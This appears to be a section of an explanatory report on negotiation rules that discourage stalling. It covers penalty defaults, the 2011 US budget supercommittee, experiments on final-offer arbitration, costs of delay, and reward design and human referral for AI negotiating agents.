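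In most of these experiments, a model also had no reason to wait. In the supply-chain, tournament and price negotiations, it got nothing if the talks failed. Sehgal and colleagues gave both sides an equally good alternative that they could take immediately. Ali's fallback payoffs were valuable, but there was only one vote, so a model had nothing to delay. A model that settled under these conditions may still have been able and willing to stall for a better reward.

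To test whether an agent is unable or unwilling to use a favourable default, a researcher could give it a default of 80 out of 100 points, received only if ten messages pass without a deal, and tell it that ending without a deal is acceptable. The agent should then refuse any offer below 80. If it accepts 60, the researcher can ask what it would have received by waiting. A wrong answer means the agent misunderstood its position, but if it answers 80, it gave up 20 points for some other reason, such as a preference for agreement.

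## Which rules discourage stalling?

People who set the rules of a negotiation can change what happens if it fails, who decides that outcome, and how much each side loses by waiting. Developers of AI negotiators can also change what their agents know and what training rewards. Researchers have tested only some of these measures on AI, and those tests used negotiations where neither side gained by letting time run out.

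| Measure | Main evidence | Tried on AI negotiators? |
|---|---|---|
| A harsher default | Theory, experiments with people, one political case | No |
| Final-offer arbitration | Experiments with people | No |
| Payoffs that shrink with delay | Theory, experiments with people and language models | Yes |
| An uncertain deadline | Theory | No |
| Showing the time left | Experiments with language models | Yes |
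| A different no-deal reward | Theory, comparisons between training experiments | Not on its own |
| A training penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit | Training experiments | Yes |
| Fixed formats and automatic checks for messages | A small experiment with language models | Yes |
| Referring deadlocks to a person | Experiments on arbitration between people | No |

### Penalty defaults

A party that is stalling to get the default outcome will stop if that outcome becomes bad enough for it. In 1989 the law and economics scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a legal version of this remedy, the "penalty default". Courts often have to fill gaps in contracts, and Boardman (2013) explains in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* that a penalty default fills the gap with a term that at least one party dislikes. To avoid that term, the party has a reason to reveal what it knows and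 agree on a different one.

Ayres and Gertner's best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English case in which a mill stood idle for several extra days because a carrier was slow to deliver its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court did not make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under this rule, customers who stand to lose an unusual amount have to tell the carrier beforehand and negotiate for better cover.

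The default should therefore disadvantage the party that ought to bargain or disclose something. The employer in the earlier example gains from delay because it pays $20 an hour under an expired contract and a new one would probably set $23. A law that raised the wage to $24 when the contract expired would end the employer's reason to wait. But the union would then prefer the $24 default to a $23 contract and could stall instead. To avoid this, the law would have to punish the employer without rewarding the union, for example with a fine paid to the state.

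The main objection is that lawmakers have to know in advance which side will stall. They also have little practical experience to guide them because, according to Boardman, scholars still disagree about which existing rules, if any, are penalty defaults. If the default is bad for both sides, lawmakers don't have to choose between them, but it may still favour one.

### A default that hurts both sides

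Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points and would each get 40 without a deal. Nash's rule, which here splits the gain from a deal equally, gives them 50 each. To make them settle, a lawmaker changes the default to 20 points for A and nothing for B. Failing to agree now leaves B 40 points worse off than before, but A only 20. Under Nash's rule, A now gets 60 points and B gets 40.

A gained 10 points from a change that halved its default. It now has less reason to wait for the default, since a deal is worth 40 points more to it than the default is. But it has more reason to hold out during the talks. If B offers an even split and the talks then fail, B would lose 50 points and A only 30, so A can more safely ask for more.

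A penalty that takes the same number of points from each side would leave the terms of the deal unchanged. With defaults of 10 each, the division is still 50–50, and each side gains 40 points instead of 10 by agreeing. Equal penalties are hard to design, because a fine of $1 million may ruin one company and barely affect another.

### The budget committee of 2011

The United States Congress tried a default of this kind in August 2011. It created a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans and gave it until 23 November to agree on a plan to reduce the government's deficit. If Congress did not enact savings of at least $1.2 trillion, automatic spending cuts would follow. The cuts would take about $55 billion a year from defence and the same from other spending for nine years, as the Baker Institute's *Reflecting on the Budget Control Act of 2011 and Its Relevance Now* describes. Lower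 interest payments would supply the remaining $216 billion of the $1.2 trillion.

The committee announced on 21 November that it had failed, and the automatic cuts began in March 2013. Thurber (2012), in *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee*, argues that the threat was too weak. Congress had delayed the cuts for more than a year, and within a month of starting work, members were discussing how to undo some of them, especially those to defence.

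The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* suggests that the delay before the automatic cuts was meant to give Congress until the start of 2013 to pass other savings if the committee failed. But a second chance also makes failing the first time less serious. If A's default falls from 40 points to zero, but A sees an even chance that someone will restore the 40 points before A loses anything, A should value the default at 20.

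Each party could also see advantages in the automatic cuts. The cuts did not raise taxes, which many Republicans had pledged never to do, and they spared Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment benefits, which mattered to many Democrats. Thurber adds that party leaders may have hoped to blame the other side in the 2012 election. So a penalty that looks equal in dollars can leave both parties preferring the default to any offer they receive.

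This case is weak evidence against harsh defaults in general. Republicans offered $300 billion in new tax revenue and Democrats offered to cut hundreds of billions from health programmes, but neither side thought the other had offered enough. Thurber thinks the dispute over taxes was almost certainly the biggest cause of the failure. There may have been no plan that both parties preferred to the default cuts. The case does suggest that a harsh default should take effect soon and be hard for the negotiators to cancel.

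### Letting an arbitrator decide

Another remedy is to let a neutral person, an arbitrator, choose the terms if the talks fail. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any terms. The parties may then be less willing to make concessions if they expect the arbitrator to split the difference between their last offers. Researchers call this the "chilling effect" of arbitration. Suppose A demands 90 of the 100 points and B's last offer would give A 30. Splitting the difference gives A 60. If A had reduced its demand to 70, it would have received only 50.

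In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer without changing it. Major League Baseball has used it for salary disputes since the 1970s. Suppose the arbitrator will choose the offer closer to what they consider fair, and A and B think the fair figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70 points for A. If A demands 90 and B offers 30, A wins only when the arbitrator's figure is above 60, which happens a quarter of the time, so A averages 45 points. If A demands 70 instead, it wins half the time and averages 50 points.

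A should therefore lower its demand to 70 but no further, because a demand of 60 would be worth slightly less than 50. By the same reasoning, B should offer 30. The two final offers stay 40 points apart, so final-offer arbitration does not by itself make the parties agree.

Experiments have measured how often pairs fail to settle by themselves under each system. The table shows the results of three of them.

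| Experiment | Both get nothing if talks fail | Conventional arbitration | Final-offer arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | 11% | 34% | At least as high as conventional |
| Kritikos | 8% | 34% | 14% |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Not tested | 41% | 56% or 37%, depending on when the parties file their offers |

*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) used a computer to draw the arbitrator's idea of a fair result at random. *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) used a similar design with 48 pairs of students. Like the earlier study, it found more disputes under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration, though the difference was not statistically significant in every analysis.

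Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, objects that such experiments remove the problem final-offer arbitration is meant to solve, because a stubborn demand cannot sway a computer that draws a fair result at random. He therefore had graduate students arbitrate, and they did tend to split the difference. Under conventional arbitration, 12 of the 17 disputes were between a greedy bargainer and a more moderate one, and in 11 of these the arbitrator gave the greedy bargainer more than half. In all seven disputes under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator chose the offer closer to an even split.

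This supports Stevens's reasoning, but only 50 pairs bargained under each system, once each. Final-offer arbitration may also cause disputes, because each side may be too confident that the arbitrator will choose its offer. In other experiments by Dickinson, the average fair result was 500 on the scale the parties were bargaining over. Parties who wanted a low number expected 466 on average, and those who wanted a high number expected 524.

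The timing of the final offers also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024), 204 students bargained over a payment when only the recipient knew whether the case was strong or weak. When the parties talked before filing their offers with the arbitrator, 56 per cent of negotiations ended in a dispute. When they filed first, 37 per cent did, about the same as under conventional arbitration. When they talked first, 35 per cent of settlement offers were too low even for a weak case, compared with 11 per cent when they filed first. When the parties file first, both sides can see the only two results the arbitrator can choose while they negotiate. The American Arbitration Association's standard rules allow for this by having the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing.

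These experiments also provide the best laboratory evidence for harsh defaults, because far fewer pairs failed to settle when failure meant losing the whole sum. In *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, Bolton and Katok (1998) discuss the explanation that disputes become more likely when they cost less. However, the few pairs that failed to settle without arbitration got nothing, while pairs that went to arbitration still had something to divide.

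Arbitration does not help if the arbitrator is likely to favour the party that is stalling. If A expects an award of 65 points, it should refuse an offer of 60 and wait. A program could arbitrate between AI negotiators using a published formula that ignores their final offers. Kritikos's argument implies that this would remove the reason to exaggerate, but an agent might then wait for the formula's result whenever that suited it.

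### Making delay expensive

Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky found that people settle sooner when delay reduces their payoffs. Language models also did so in the supply-chain experiment, but the effect was modest, and neither side had a good default to wait for.

When the default favours one negotiator, shrinking the payoffs each round discourages stalling better if that negotiator's default shrinks too. Suppose A and B have their original defaults of 40 and 10, and the 100 points they are dividing shrink by 5 each round while the defaults stay the same. By round ten, 55 points remain, only 5 more than the defaults combined, so A loses almost nothing if the talks fail then. If A wanted the default all along, it has lost nothing by delaying. Deducting 2 points from A every round, even without a deal, would work better because it would reduce A's default to 20 points by the end.

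One objection is that these penalties also apply to useful talk, such as the supply-chain models' search for a suitable quantity. A grace period before the penalty begins would leave time for such talk. Tabacof and Joglekar gave their sellers a grace period, but they did not train any sellers without the penalty for comparison.

A fixed charge can also help a rich party wear down a poor one. The rules could instead charge only an agent that repeats an offer or makes a worse one, but an agent could avoid this charge by conceding one point each round. If it first demanded 95, it would still be demanding 86 in round ten, close to the most that B should accept.

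An uncertain deadline is harder to recommend, because it helps negotiators in Simsek and Yildiz's model but not in Damiano and colleagues' model. Language models that already lose track of a known deadline might miss an uncertain one even more often.

If A prefers its default to any deal B might offer, the simplest remedy is to let A take the 40 points and leave. The outside option principle implies that this would also weaken A's bargaining position if both sides are patient. But it is not always possible, because a court cannot give a plaintiff the verdict before the trial, and an employer that prefers the old contract already has it.

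### Showing agents the time left

Some delays are accidental, and a countdown can prevent them, as it did for some models in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. Later tests on three models compared the countdown with simpler substitutes. Repeating the original time limit in every message did not reliably bring the same benefit, and telling agents to estimate the remaining time helped some models and harmed others, so it is safer for the software to supply the actual time left.

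A clock gives an agent that stalls deliberately no reason to stop. It may even help the agent, because knowing exactly when the talks end lets it save its toughest demand for the last offer. Developers should therefore combine a clock with a rule that reduces what an agent gains by waiting.

### Choosing the no-deal reward

Subtracting points in training whenever an agent fails to reach a deal, in order to discourage stalling, can teach it to accept bad deals. Suppose A's owner gets 40 points by default, but A scores −30 in training for every failure. If B offers 10 points, A scores 10 by accepting and −30 by refusing, so it learns to accept, and its owner gets 30 points less than the default.

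Tabacof and Joglekar's penalty for failure was reasonable because their sellers had nothing to fall back on, but it would be wrong for an owner with a valuable default.

Even without a special penalty, training can replace failed negotiations with deals that are worth nothing to the model. In one of the tasks Hua and colleagues studied, dividing a set of goods, reinforcement learning reduced failed negotiations from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent, compared with a model trained only by imitation. The share of negotiations in which the model earned nothing fell less, from 4.7 to 2.5 per cent. If every failure earned nothing, deals worth nothing to the model rose from 0.2 to 2 per cent of all negotiations.

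A better method is to penalise deals that are worse than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues recommend this to stop agents like theirs from accepting losses. Liu and colleagues had already tried a similar penalty, and their buyer almost entirely stopped exceeding its budget within the first few training steps. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) and *Learning to Sell* (2026) also treat a sale below cost as a violation of the seller's instructions. In an example from *Learning to Sell*, the seller turned down $40 for an item that had cost it $42.07.

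For an agent with a good default, the limit should be the value of that default. If A's default is worth 40 points and we score its deals by how much they exceed 40, a deal worth 30 scores −10 and no deal scores zero. A therefore has reason to refuse that deal even without an extra penalty.

A reward that accurately reflects the owner's interests also teaches an agent to stall when stalling benefits the owner. The developer could subtract points for each round of delay, but an owner who gains from stalling has no reason to want this. To protect the other side, the negotiation's rules have to penalise delay, so that the penalty also falls on the owner.

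### Checking messages and calling in a person

Software can also check each message before the other agent receives it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested this on two language models. When agents had to follow a fixed structure for making offers, every negotiation ended in agreement, compared with about 97 and 93 per cent in free conversation. With 30 negotiations in each group, that is only one or two more agreements per model. Automatic checks also made the results vary less. But a check on form alone would not stop an agent from demanding 95 points in every round, as long as each demand was correctly written.

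A person could recognise a pattern of stalling. For example, after four rounds without a better offer from either side, the software could send the record to the two owners or to a neutral mediator. Whoever reviews the record would also need to know the default outcomes, or they might think an agent was stalling when it had no acceptable deal available.

Experiments with people suggest that the mediator should begin with a recommendation that neither side has to accept. *Alternative dispute resolution* (Dickinson, 2014) reports that such recommendations reduced disputes in the laboratory, even when the arbitrator later ignored them. They probably give both sides a more realistic idea of what they could get. But people who have used binding arbitration are more likely to use it again, and an AI agent might learn the same habit if training rewarded it for settlements that a person had arranged.

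Waiting for a human mediator also takes time, so A could cause a deadlock just to use up the remaining rounds. Stopping the clock during the referral would prevent this if the default takes effect on a fixed date. If the default is an old contract that continues while the parties talk, stopping the clock would help A, so the mediator would need a deadline too.
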